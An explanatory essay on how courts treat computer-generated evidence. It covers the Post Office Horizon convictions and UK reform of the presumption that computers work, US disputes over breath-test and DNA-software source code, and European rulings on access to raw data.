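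The defence had learned of one bug, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who testified for the prosecution, told the jury that it had not affected the defendant's branch. The jury did not know that in 2006 one of his colleagues had written that the problem had existed for years and affected a number of branches most weeks. In 2010 Fujitsu and the Post Office had also discussed a different bug that affected about 60 branches, and the meeting notes recorded a warning that it might affect ongoing legal cases.

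In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had known about bugs that he left out of his evidence. Jenkins told the public inquiry in 2024 that nobody had explained an expert witness's duties to him. Misra's trial is the clearest test of the presumption because she did what the law expects of a defendant who doubts a computer. She hired an expert, pointed to a real bug and asked for the records, but the jury still convicted her.

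#### The judgments

The sub-postmasters obtained the records through a civil claim. Computer Weekly, a trade publication that has followed the affair since 2009, reports that 555 of them sued and that Peter Fraser heard the case. In his Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, Fraser found that bugs could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. He called the Post Office's position "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". The Post Office had at first resisted handing over Fujitsu's log of known errors, which was among the most important evidence.

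In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*, including those of Hamilton and Misra, and upheld three. The court focused on what it called Horizon cases, in which the prosecution depended on Horizon's reliability and had no independent evidence of a loss. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system. It also said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by insisting that Horizon was reliable, treating a shortfall on a screen as a real loss, and leaving the accused to show that nothing was missing.

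Appeals were slow, so Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. It quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland for dishonesty offences at branches that used Horizon, without individual appeals. The Act excluded people whose appeals the Court of Appeal had already rejected, as well as prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which ministers said relied on other evidence. According to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026), the department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters over benefit fraud, with support from the Post Office.

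The Act does not cover Capture either, a simpler accounting program that branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that there were fewer than 30 Capture cases. The first, brought on behalf of a woman who had died, had reached the Court of Appeal. The Post Office was opposing it, even though the government had agreed to compensate Capture's victims. The dispute continued in June, when campaigners told the Post Office that there was a clear case that the convictions were unsafe (Computer Weekly, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, 2026).

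Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. He found that a number of senior and junior Post Office employees knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the affair.

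### Was the presumption to blame?

Ministers and campaigners disagree about how much of this the presumption caused. When the Ministry of Justice invited views on the rule in January 2025, it attributed the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. Prosecutors who hide error logs can defeat almost any rule of evidence. The 2021 judgment supports the ministry's explanation, because the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions over those failures and did not criticise the presumption.

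The presumption that a computer system works made it easier for an organisation to hide the log. Without it, the organisation would have to show that its system works, so it would at least have to ask its engineers, and their answers would create documents that a defence lawyer could request. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and former director of the campaign group Liberty, said in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases. That accurately describes the practical burden, though the formal burden stayed with the prosecution.

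### The reform dispute

Nine lawyers and computer scientists, including Ladkin, Thomas, Stephen Mason and the barrister Paul Marshall, sent the ministry a scheme, published in 2021 as *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence*. The scheme would first require a party relying on computer evidence to disclose the system's known errors and records of how its operator handled faults, changes and security. If those documents were missing or revealed serious problems, that party would have to prove that the problems had not affected the evidence.

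Some responses to the 2025 call for evidence proposed shifting the burden of proof more generally. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on probabilistic AI in criminal justice, called for developers and prosecutors to prove that a system is reliable. It also called for prosecutors to treat the error rates of tools such as face recognition as evidence that may help the accused.

The call closed in April 2025, and the ministry promised a summary of the responses "in due course". Peers tired of waiting used the Victims and Courts Bill to press for a change in the law. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would simply have restored section 69. Its supporters included Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters as an MP.

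Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, accepted that it is extremely difficult for a defendant to prove that a computer was not working. According to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, she objected that the amendment would cover text messages, driving licence records, doctors' notes and the police's own criminal records, and might bring the courts "to a standstill". She could see a different case for a narrower rule, limited to convictions based solely or mainly on a computer's evidence. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment and introduced a new version in March.

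The amendment in the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would have abolished the presumption but allowed a court to admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Court rules would have had to give the other side a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence.

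Levitt had by then sent Arbuthnot a letter comparing the rules in other countries. According to Arbuthnot's summary in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom and Baroness Chakrabarti* (2026), France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. Arbuthnot observed that none of these countries' criminal courts had ground to a halt. This fairly answers the prediction of a standstill, but a summary of foreign rules doesn't show how strictly judges apply them, and English judges did not apply section 69 very strictly.

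A meeting with Levitt also left Arbuthnot believing that she meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, rather than through legislation. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, called this a "quick fix" in the same debate, which Parallel Parliament also reproduces. She asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system.

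The Bill became law that spring. On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, the judges and lawyers who write the rules, approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer worked. According to the agenda, the draft is meant to encourage compliance with "existing statutory conditions for admissibility", so the change would be modest. One of those conditions, in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, is that when a machine's statement depends on information a person supplied, that information must be proved accurate. In a Horizon case, that would test whether a cashier had typed in the right amount, but not whether Fujitsu's code had then recorded it four times. The same section expressly preserves the presumption that a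 mechanical device was properly set.

*The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made on 29 June and most of which took effect on 5 October, did not include even this modest change. They did not amend the part of the rules on hearsay, where the draft belonged. The presumption was still in force nearly two years after the ministry opened its call for evidence.

### Which change would help the accused?

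Restoring section 69 would put the duty on the side that can carry it out, but it would probably not have saved Misra. The Post Office called a Fujitsu engineer who vouched for Horizon, and a court that accepted a store detective's word in *Shephard* would surely have accepted his. It might have helped people like Hamilton more. The Post Office would have needed somebody to vouch for the system before it could threaten a trial, and a sub-postmaster deciding whether to plead guilty could have asked who that was. The delay that Levitt feared is a real drawback, since section 69 dates from a time when few cases involved a phone.

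The March amendment avoids most of that cost, because few defendants dispute that a text message is genuine. Its weak point is the exception for evidence that nobody can reasonably challenge. A judge might well have put Horizon's records in that category in 2005, when thousands of branches used the system daily and no defendant could name a bug. Unless the accused sees the fault records before the judge decides whether a challenge is reasonable, the exception could bring the presumption back.

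A duty to disclose known faults directly helps an accused person who has to show that the computer was wrong, and it takes little work to meet where an operator already keeps an error log. The Post Office failed to comply with its existing general duty of disclosure, so a further duty would need a different sanction. The 2021 scheme's sanction is that a party that produces no log has to prove that the system was reliable, so a missing log harms the accuser's case instead of the defendant's. The scheme works less well for faults that nobody has recorded. The Post Office tended to blame shortfalls on the sub-postmaster, and an organisation that does this will log few faults.

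The ministry favours reforming the rule for evidence that software generates, such as output from accounting systems and automated fraud detection, while keeping the presumption for evidence that a device merely captures or records. Its examples of captured evidence are photographs, messages, phone extraction reports and breathalyser readouts. Breathalysers fit poorly in that list because they calculate their result, and that number can be the whole case against a driver. A better reason to treat them differently is that the Home Secretary has to approve each model used for evidence, and the machine checks itself against a sample of known strength during every test. Horizon had no comparable safeguards. A line based on whether someone independent regularly tests the system would be easier to defend than one based on whether the system generates or captures evidence.

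Levitt suggests a rule for convictions that rest solely or mainly on a computer's evidence, which would avoid the need to classify machines. The rule also resembles the Court of Appeal's definition of a Horizon case. Combined with mandatory disclosure of known faults, it seems the most promising of these options, because it would leave routine records alone and put the duty on the prosecution where a mistake does the most harm. Lawyers would argue over the word "mainly", and a prosecutor could try to escape the rule with weak corroboration, such as a false cash declaration prompted by the shortfall itself. The Post Office would have had to rely on such corroboration in Misra's case, where it had no other evidence that any money was missing.

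## Can the accused inspect the software and its data?

Seema Misra's lawyers asked for Horizon's fault records and never received all of them. American drivers accused by breath-alcohol machines have fought for similar material for about 20 years, and courts have granted enough of it to show what an accused person gains by inspecting it. Experts read the machines' source code in New Jersey and Minnesota, while in Massachusetts the important material was a set of worksheets.

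In all three states it is an offence to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent or more, whether or not the alcohol affected the driving. A driver who cannot challenge the machine may therefore have little left to argue.

### From breath to a figure

The Alcotest 7110, which New Jersey police began using in 2000, measures each breath in two ways. It passes infrared energy through the sample, and the software works out the alcohol level from how much the sample absorbs. It also sends a little of the breath to a fuel cell, where the alcohol reacts and produces an electric current. The software adds up that current over time, and more alcohol produces a larger total.

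Both methods measure alcohol in breath, but the statute sets a limit for blood. The software converts one to the other by assuming that blood holds 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. The true ratio varies from person to person. Someone with a ratio of 1,800 to 1 and a legal blood alcohol level of 0.07 per cent would get a reading of about 0.082. Such people are rare, and the fixed ratio gives most drivers a reading below their true level.

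Before the test, the machine checks itself on a solution with a known strength of 0.10 per cent and stops unless it reads between 0.095 and 0.105. The driver then gives two breaths, which yield four readings. If the readings are too far apart, the machine prompts the driver for a third breath. It reports the lowest acceptable reading, truncated to two decimal places. The software therefore determines which breaths count and which reading to report, and the check on the known solution does not test either step.

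### What the code showed in New Jersey

Twenty New Jersey defendants together challenged the Alcotest. Its manufacturer, Draeger, at first refused to release the source code, so the retired judge appointed by the New Jersey Supreme Court to hear the evidence had to rely on tests with samples of known strength. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the court saw considerable force in the argument that how a machine works hardly matters if it keeps getting known samples right. But because the case raised constitutional rights, the court sent the matter back for a review of the code once Draeger had joined the proceedings in 2007. Two independent testing firms examined the code, including Base One Technologies, which the defendants chose.

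The most serious fault affected tests with a third breath. These produce six readings, but the programmer had set aside memory for only four, and the overflow corrupted the second fuel-cell reading. If that was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead. Suppose the second and third breaths agree well enough to count, the second fuel-cell reading is 0.079, and the next lowest is 0.081. The machine should print 0.07, which is under the limit, but it would print 0.08. An expert working for Draeger found the error, and the company's programmer admitted making it. Tests on a single known sample would have been unlikely to reveal it, because they don't require the machine to choose among six readings.

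In the version of the software under review, the state had also doubled the permitted gap between readings. This made third breaths less common, which hid the effect of the memory error. The court estimated that as many as 5 per cent of drivers might have needed a third breath without the change.

Draeger had told the state that the two measurements were completely independent, but its programmer revealed near the end of his testimony that they were not. Fuel cells react more slowly as they age and then read too low, so the software could raise the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. A driver with readings of 0.079 and 0.083 could end up at 0.080. The judges accepted that this adjustment corrected a real error and were confident that it would not cause innocent people to be convicted. But neither firm had noticed it in the code, so reading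 the code was evidently not enough to understand it. The defendants learned about the adjustment only because the programmer had to answer questions under oath.

Reviewers also found that someone had switched off a feature that would have shut the machine down after a catastrophic error. The defence expert counted thousands of programming errors, most of which the court regarded as matters of style.

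The court ruled the Alcotest reliable, subject to conditions:

- Draeger had to fix the memory error and switch the shutdown feature back on. Until then, prosecutors had to recalculate every result based on three breaths.
- The state had to restore the narrower gap between readings and recalibrate the machines every six months instead of every year.
- Only Draeger could change the software. Each printout had to show the version in use, and the state had to announce any revision in detail.
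- Prosecutors had to give every defendant 12 documents about the machine's calibration and testing. Draeger had to offer defence lawyers training at a reasonable price.

Defence lawyers later argued that the state had not complied, but the court rejected the claim, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013). The ruling covered only one model, the 7110. When Draeger discontinued it, the state had to ask the court to consider its successor, in *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham*.

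### What a driver had to show in Minnesota

In *State v. Underdahl* (2009), the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled that defendants who want to see the code must make "some plausible showing" that it would help their defence. Two men charged with drunk driving, Dale Underdahl and Timothy Brunner, had asked for the code of the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, an infrared breath-testing machine made by CMI of Kentucky. Underdahl lost, having argued only that attacking the testing method was his one way to contest the result. Brunner won after filing nine exhibits, including a computer scientist's testimony about flaws in voting machines and the defence report on the code from New Jersey.

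Brunner met this lenient test largely by attaching a report of what others had discovered. The first defendant to question a new program has no such report to attach. Two justices thought Underdahl had done enough, because his guilt depended on the reading and the reading depended on the code. They also pointed out that he had already won access to the code in the civil case over his driving licence, where he had less at stake.

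Judges granted such requests in more than 4,200 cases across the state, and the Supreme Court assigned the dispute to a single judge. Computer Forensic Services, the firm the drivers had hired, concluded that the machine's measurements were valid, and the drivers' other experts did not persuade the judge otherwise. The Minnesota Supreme Court's *In re Source Code Evidentiary Hearings* (2012) upheld his ruling that the numerical results were reliable, which the state had to show only on the "more likely than not" standard.

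The review did find one serious fault, in the code that accepts or rejects a breath. The machine normally required 1.1 litres of air, but a software change raised this to about 1.8 litres for people who blew very hard. It could then reject an adequate breath as a "deficient sample", and an officer could charge the driver with refusing the test. The judge limited the remedy to these reports, barring them unless independent evidence, such as an officer's observation that the driver had not blown too hard, showed that the software was not to blame.

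The ruling also stopped drivers from raising the rejected arguments about the code at their own trials, although the court said that new evidence could reopen the question. Three justices dissented because they thought flaws in the code would sometimes help a jury decide how much weight to give a reading. Their concern seems reasonable, because a machine reliable enough for its readings to be admitted can still be wrong about one driver, and drivers who took no part in the hearing had no say in how their side argued it. But thousands of trials about the same 1,113 pages of code would have been very expensive and would probably have produced contradictory verdicts.

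### The records behind the machine

Evidence about maintenance and calibration revealed the largest known failures in breath testing. In Massachusetts, a state police unit called the Office of Alcohol Testing certified every breath machine once a year. Its scientists recorded the steps on worksheets but had no written procedure to follow until September 2014.

Hundreds of drivers challenged the machine then in use, the Alcotest 9510, and in 2016 a judge ordered the office to produce all its worksheets. It handed over more than 2,000, very few of which recorded a failure. After a ten-day hearing, the judge found that the machine could produce reliable results but that the office's methods before September 2014 could not ensure them. He admitted the later results but excluded the earlier ones unless prosecutors could prove that the particular machine had been properly calibrated.

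In August 2017 a hearing in one driver's case revealed worksheets for failed certifications that the office had withheld. A public records request then uncovered hundreds more. State investigators found that the office's head had told scientists to leave failed worksheets out of their responses and had insisted on removing any that they included. The prosecutors did not know this and had assured the judge that they had disclosed everything.

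In *Commonwealth v. Lindsey A. Hallinan* (2023), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that government misconduct involving the Alcotest 9510 breath test had violated the rights of about 27,000 defendants. Hallinan's reading was 0.23 per cent, nearly three times the limit, and after her lawyer told her that the case was unwinnable, she admitted in 2013 that the prosecution had enough evidence to convict her. The lower court refused to let her withdraw the admission because she could not connect the misconduct to her own test. The Supreme Judicial Court removed that burden. Courts must now presume serious government misconduct in the case of anyone convicted with the help of an Alcotest 9510 result from June 2011 to April 2019. Prosecutors cannot rebut that presumption or use the result at a new trial.

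Defendants who pleaded guilty must still show that the misconduct influenced their plea, as the Massachusetts Appeals Court (2025) confirmed. In another case that year, the court refused to automatically reverse the conviction of a man who had driven into a house and admitted drinking, saying that it could not overrule the higher court and that the other evidence against him was overwhelming. A third decision, which Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly covered in March 2025, required an evidentiary hearing before a defendant could withdraw his plea. These rulings make sense for a driver with strong evidence against him, but they are harder on someone like Hallinan, who has to reconstruct, years later, why she pleaded guilty.

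New Jersey had a similar failure after its code review. In 2016 prosecutors charged Marc Dennis, a state police coordinator, with skipping a temperature check when he calibrated Alcotests and falsely certifying that he had done it. The check uses an independent thermometer, and a wrong temperature distorts the calibration and every later reading. Machines he had calibrated had been used to test 20,667 people. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court found that the state had not shown that results were reliable without the check, and ruled those results inadmissible. The court did not criticise the software. The state had taken about a year to notify the people affected.

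In both states, the readings would have been in doubt even if the code had been perfect. This suggests that an accused person who can get only one kind of material should often ask for the calibration and repair records. They concern the machine that tested her, and a lawyer can read them without hiring a programmer. One review of the code can serve everyone tested with the same version, but the calibration and repair records differ from machine to machine.

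The records an accused person receives may be false. If the charge against Dennis was right, a driver who asked for the calibration certificate would have received a false one. The court therefore urged the state to record the thermometer's actual readings, which are harder to fake convincingly than a statement that someone took them.

### Trade secrets

Software companies often respond to requests for their code by saying it is a trade secret. According to *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology* (Siems, Strandburg and Vincent, 2022), the first US ruling on whether trade secrecy can keep forensic software from a defendant came in a 2006 Florida breath-test case, and judges have mostly sided with the companies since. The usual justification is that developing such software is expensive, and a company that has to reveal its code may lose its customers to a rival that copies it.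 Fewer companies would then invest, and courts would have worse evidence.

Siems and colleagues reply that police laboratories want software whose results courts will admit, and each ruling that admits a product makes the next one easier to obtain. A rival who copied the code would not inherit those rulings. Besides, trade secret law exists mainly to stop theft and industrial espionage, not disclosure under a court order. They also argue that secrecy weakens the incentive to build accurate tools. The buyers are police and laboratories, whom society rewards directly for solving crimes and only indirectly for avoiding wrongful convictions, so somebody else has to look for the errors that harm innocent people. Their reply is strongest for products made for the courtroom, since a company that sells face recognition mainly to businesses has more to lose from a leak.

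In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues against a special privilege that lets companies withhold relevant evidence because it is commercially valuable. Criminal courts already limit requests to relevant material, and they can order defence lawyers not to share what they receive. She argues that a privilege adds little protection to those rules and invites companies to claim secrecy too often. The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Acts, introduced in Congress in 2019 and 2021, would have abolished the privilege in criminal cases. The 2021 version would also have given defendants a right to the source code.

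The compromise is a protective order, which lets defence experts examine the code but requires them to keep it confidential. The judge who heard the evidence in New Jersey foresaw one in 2006, according to *Judge releases findings regarding Alcotest DWI machine* (2007), and a New Jersey appeal court later required access on such terms for DNA software. The history of both breath machines supports this approach, since courts obtained a full review and the manufacturers stayed in business. But the terms can make access nearly useless. One of the Minnesota drivers' experts travelled to Kentucky and spent six and a half hours with the Intoxilyzer code, including time spent reviewing his notes. To read all of it in that time, he would have had to read nearly three pages a minute. A useful order would let experts search the code with their own tools, run it on test cases and question someone who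 wrote it, as the lawyers in New Jersey eventually could.

### When the vendor holds the evidence

US prosecutors have a constitutional duty, established in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), to disclose important evidence that favours the accused. The duty covers what the police and others acting for the government know, even if the prosecutor does not, so the Massachusetts office's secrecy counted against the state. A private vendor's error log is usually outside the duty, because selling software to the police does not by itself make a company part of the prosecution. If a company had certified the Massachusetts machines and withheld the failed worksheets, the defendants would have had a much weaker claim.

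Discovery rules govern what each side must hand over before trial, and they generally require the state to produce only material it possesses or controls. Minnesota argued that it could not produce the Intoxilyzer code because CMI owned it. The state supreme court disagreed, since the state's request for bids had said that copyrightable material produced under the contract would belong to the state. Without that clause, the defendants might have had to seek an order against a company in Kentucky, which typically requires courts in both states to cooperate.

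A defendant's access can therefore depend on a contract that a purchasing department signed years before the arrest. Forensic Research Group's *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test* reports that New Jersey's contract with Draeger prohibited the state from reverse-engineering the Alcotest. An agency that accepts such a term gives up its own ability to check the evidence, as well as the defendant's. Requiring access to code, error logs and test results in every contract for software used to accuse people would cost little, and the vendor could include any commercial risk in its price.

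### Raw data in Europe

European courts have treated the problem as a matter of the right to a fair trial, and have focused more on data than on code. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 1993 that a court can rely on a speed reading from a "standardised measurement procedure", a method with conditions uniform enough that it should give the same result every time. Unless there are concrete signs of an error, the judge needs to state only the method and the safety margin deducted from the reading. This saves a lot of time in minor cases, but it puts the practical burden on drivers, who must point to a specific sign of error in a device they have never examined.

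In November 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave drivers a way to look for errors in a speed measurement. A driver fined for speeding had asked for the device's raw measurement data, its maintenance file and its calibration certificate. The authorities refused some of this material, and the lower courts convicted him partly because he had not identified a concrete error. The Constitutional Court found that this violated his right to a fair trial. A driver may see information outside the case file if he asks in time, it relates to the accusation, and it could be relevant to his defence. He does not have to show an error first. The court left the 1993 rule in place, so a driver who finds nothing in the data will still lose.

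German courts have disagreed about devices that delete their raw data. In 2019 the Saarland Constitutional Court ruled that readings from such a device were unusable because nobody could check them afterwards. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints that sought to establish a national duty to store raw data. It held that the complainants had not adequately explained why a right to see existing information should oblige the state to create more. The distinction is coherent, but it gives manufacturers a poor incentive, because a device that stores nothing leaves nothing to disclose and puts the driver back where he was before 2020.

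In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher whom Turkish courts had sentenced to more than six years in prison for belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. The decisive evidence was his alleged use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that the authorities associated with the group they blamed for the 2016 coup attempt. The courts relied on reports derived from server data that the national intelligence agency had obtained. Yalçınkaya denied using the app.

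The Strasbourg judges found a violation because the Turkish courts had given the defendant no reason for withholding the raw data, had not responded to his request for an independent examination, and had failed to answer his doubts about the data's reliability. Those doubts had some basis, since Turkish prosecutors had acknowledged in 2017 that other apps had connected more than 11,000 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without their owners' knowledge. The judges did not hold that an accused person must always receive the raw data.

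The court also found that the Turkish judges had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of membership, although the offence requires knowledge and intent. Better access to the data would not have corrected that error, because even an accurate record of who used an app does not show what each user knew. Despite the ruling, a Turkish court convicted Yalçınkaya again in 2024. In July 2025 the European court found the same violations in the cases of 239 other people, in *Demirhan and Others v. Türkiye*.

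## What must prosecutors prove before a DNA program's result reaches a jury?

An American judge must decide whether jurors may hear the software's result, regardless of what the defence has inspected. Prosecutors must convince the judge that the program's method is more likely than not reliable, but they don't have to show that the result is right. Some of the most detailed rulings on proving reliability concern DNA programs. Lawyers mainly dispute whether the defence needs the source code, whether outsiders must have tested the software, and how closely the test samples must resemble the one in the case.

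### From a swab to a likelihood ratio

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at about 20 fixed points on the chromosomes, called loci. At each locus a short sequence repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Each variant is called an allele. Everybody inherits one allele from each parent, so a person with 11 repeats from one parent and 15 from the other has the genotype 11,15 at that locus. The laboratory copies the DNA, sorts the copies by length and produces a chart with a peak for each allele, which is higher when there is more DNA.

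A DNA sample from one person normally has at most two peaks per locus, so an analyst can read it by eye. A gun or a door handle may carry DNA from several people, and the peaks are not labeled by person. An analyst can sometimes separate two people if one left much more DNA than the other. Judge Lemieux explained in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a murder case, that mixtures of three or more people are generally too difficult for a human alone. Probabilistic genotyping software was built for these mixtures, and it weighs the combinations of genotypes that could have produced the peaks. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) describes STRmix and TrueAllele as the two leading programs and reports that 91 US laboratories used STRmix by March 2025.

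Small samples complicate the task. If only a few copies of an allele reach the test tube, its peak may be missing, which analysts call drop-out. Contamination can add a stray peak, and the copying process creates small false peaks beside real ones. Laboratories therefore set a height below which they ignore peaks.

The analyst must also tell the program how many people contributed. Five peaks at one locus imply at least three people, but there may be more, because people can share alleles, especially if they are related. Bode Technology, the private laboratory in the Caneiro case, tested STRmix by entering the wrong number. When the number was too low, STRmix often stopped and reported that the sample was not plausible. When it was too high, the likelihood ratios fell for people who had left little DNA.

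The program then runs a simulation called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with a random guess at each person's genotype and how much DNA they left, calculates the peaks this would produce, and compares them with the real ones. It then changes the guess slightly, keeping changes that improve the fit and sometimes keeping one that worsens it to avoid getting stuck. It discards the early steps (100,000 accepted steps in the procedure Lemieux described) because they depend on the starting guess. A genotype's weight is the share of the remaining steps that include it.

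Suppose that two people left DNA on a gun, and that one locus shows tall peaks at 11 and 13 and a very short one at 15. The tall peaks come from one person with genotype 11,13. The police suspect that a particular man is the other. The likelihood ratio is:

LR = P(peaks | the suspect and one unknown person left the DNA) / P(peaks | two unknown people left the DNA)

The 11,13 person appears in both halves and cancels out, which leaves:

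LR = weight of the suspect's genotype / sum over all possible genotypes of (weight × share of the population with that genotype)

If 10 per cent of alleles in the population are 11s, 20 per cent are 13s and 10 per cent are 15s, the share of people with genotype 11,15 is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. The product is doubled because the 11 can come from either parent. The weights below are invented.

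| Second person's genotype | Weight | Share of population | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,15 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 13,15 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| 15,15 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 15 and an allele that dropped out | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.033 |

A suspect with genotype 11,15 gets a ratio of 0.3 / 0.033, or about 9. A suspect with genotype 12,15 gets about 3, so the evidence favours the claim that he contributed, even though the sample has no peak at 12.

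If the program had ruled out drop-out and given the other three genotypes equal weight, the first suspect's ratio would have been about 14 and the second's zero. The program multiplies its ratios across all the loci, so a gap between 9 and 14 repeated at 20 loci would make the final figures differ by a factor of more than 8,000, with no programming error in either calculation.

### What the judge decides

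Federal judges apply Rule 702 using factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They ask whether anyone can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use, and whether the relevant scientific field generally accepts it. No single factor is decisive. New Jersey adopted a similar test for criminal cases in 2023.

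The judge rules on the method, and the jury decides how much weight the result deserves. Defendants often lose challenges to the evidence because a judge can accept a criticism as fair and still leave it for cross-examination. A 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was meant to limit this. Its drafting committee complained that many courts had wrongly left juries to decide whether an expert had a sufficient basis for an opinion and had applied the method properly.

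In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit overruled a trial judge who had excluded a STRmix result. According to Brann's summary in *United States v. Anderson* (2023), the appeals court reasoned that scientists can test the program on mixtures they make themselves, because they know whose DNA is in them. The court cited a study in which STRmix correctly excluded 99.1 per cent of 300,000 people who were not in a mixture. It also counted more than 50 peer-reviewed articles, at least two by people not involved in developing the software. The court left doubts about STRmix's reliability at low levels of DNA to cross-examination or the defendant's own testing.

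### *United States v. Anderson*

Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag that also held the ID of Hunter Anderson, who was barred from possessing a gun because he was a convicted felon. The state police laboratory found DNA from several people on the gun but could not determine whether any of it was his. Police sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software calculated that the DNA mixture was 11.5 trillion times more likely if Anderson had contributed than if another Caucasian had.

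Brann, the trial judge, held a two-day hearing. Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics, testified for the government, and Anderson called two computer scientists, Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews. Brann ruled the evidence admissible. Anderson then pleaded guilty, so no jury heard the DNA evidence, but he kept the right to appeal the ruling. He received 78 months in prison.

In March 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling. Judge Bove, in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), called TrueAllele "reliable enough". The government had listed 42 validation studies. Eight were peer-reviewed, and Perlin co-wrote seven of those. Bove thought Perlin's authorship mattered little because the reviewers were independent and anonymous.

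Much of the error-rate evidence came from Perlin too. He relied on a 2014 study of Virginia casework that he had conducted with the state's Department of Forensic Science. The false positive rate in that study was 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000. Perlin estimated that human analysts err in 2 to 6 per cent of comparisons. He said false positives become rarer as the likelihood ratio rises, and put the chance of error in Anderson's case at about one in 146 trillion.

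The general principle behind that last estimate is sound. Among non-contributors, a set of peaks E occurs with probability P(E | not a contributor). Multiplying this by the likelihood ratio for E gives P(E | contributor), and these probabilities add up to 1 over every possible set of peaks. The average ratio for non-contributors is therefore 1, so no more than one in *x* of them can score *x* or higher. If more do, the program is overstating its evidence. Researchers can check this by running it on many known non-contributors.

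However, this holds only if the program's probabilities are right, and nobody can check them directly at such extremes. One of STRmix's creators says people have run 9 billion such comparisons on his program, but even that many would be too few to test a ratio of 11.5 trillion. Nobody has observed an error rate of one in 146 trillion, so that estimate must come from the model whose reliability was in dispute. The estimate also leaves out laboratory errors, which are far more common.

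The defence received the algorithm, the DNA profiles from the gun and from Anderson, about 27,000 other profiles from a university laboratory, records of software tests, and a log of code changes, including bug fixes. It also had the chance to use a computer running TrueAllele. Cybergenetics had also run the gun data through five unaffiliated programs and disclosed the results, which were similar to its own.

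Bove also refused the defence access to the source code, for several reasons. Under *Daubert*, a judge considers whether the method can be tested, and the defence could run tests without the code. The code merely implements an algorithm that the defence already had. One of Anderson's experts had read TrueAllele's code under a protective order in another case, but did not link any specific fault to the program at the hearing. Finally, "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device", and other rules already require prosecutors to disclose evidence.

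The second reason is weak because a program can implement a sound algorithm badly, as the memory error in New Jersey's breath machine showed. The disclosure rules cited in the last reason also offer less protection than they seem to, since they often don't cover a vendor's code. Cybergenetics was closer to the prosecution than most vendors, because it did the analysis and its founder was the expert witness.

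Anderson's defence did not use its access to show an error, and that counts against him. Bove called Anderson's remaining worries about bugs speculation. That was fair because he had a working copy of the program and an expert who had seen the code. The government has the burden of showing reliability, so the same response would be unfair to a defendant who had neither.

### Does testing make the source code unnecessary?

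Five years before *Anderson*, in *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey appeals court gave a defendant access to the code of the same program, TrueAllele. Prosecutors had used it to link Corey Pickett to a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. The Associated Press (2021) reported that the judges called such software "a profound shift in DNA forensics" and sent the case back for a hearing on the evidence. They did not decide whether TrueAllele was reliable. They considered what Pickett needed in order to challenge it, while Bove considered whether the government had shown enough to get it admitted. The rulings therefore conflict less than their outcomes suggest, but a defendant in a New Jersey state court may get code that a defendant in a federal court a few miles away does not.

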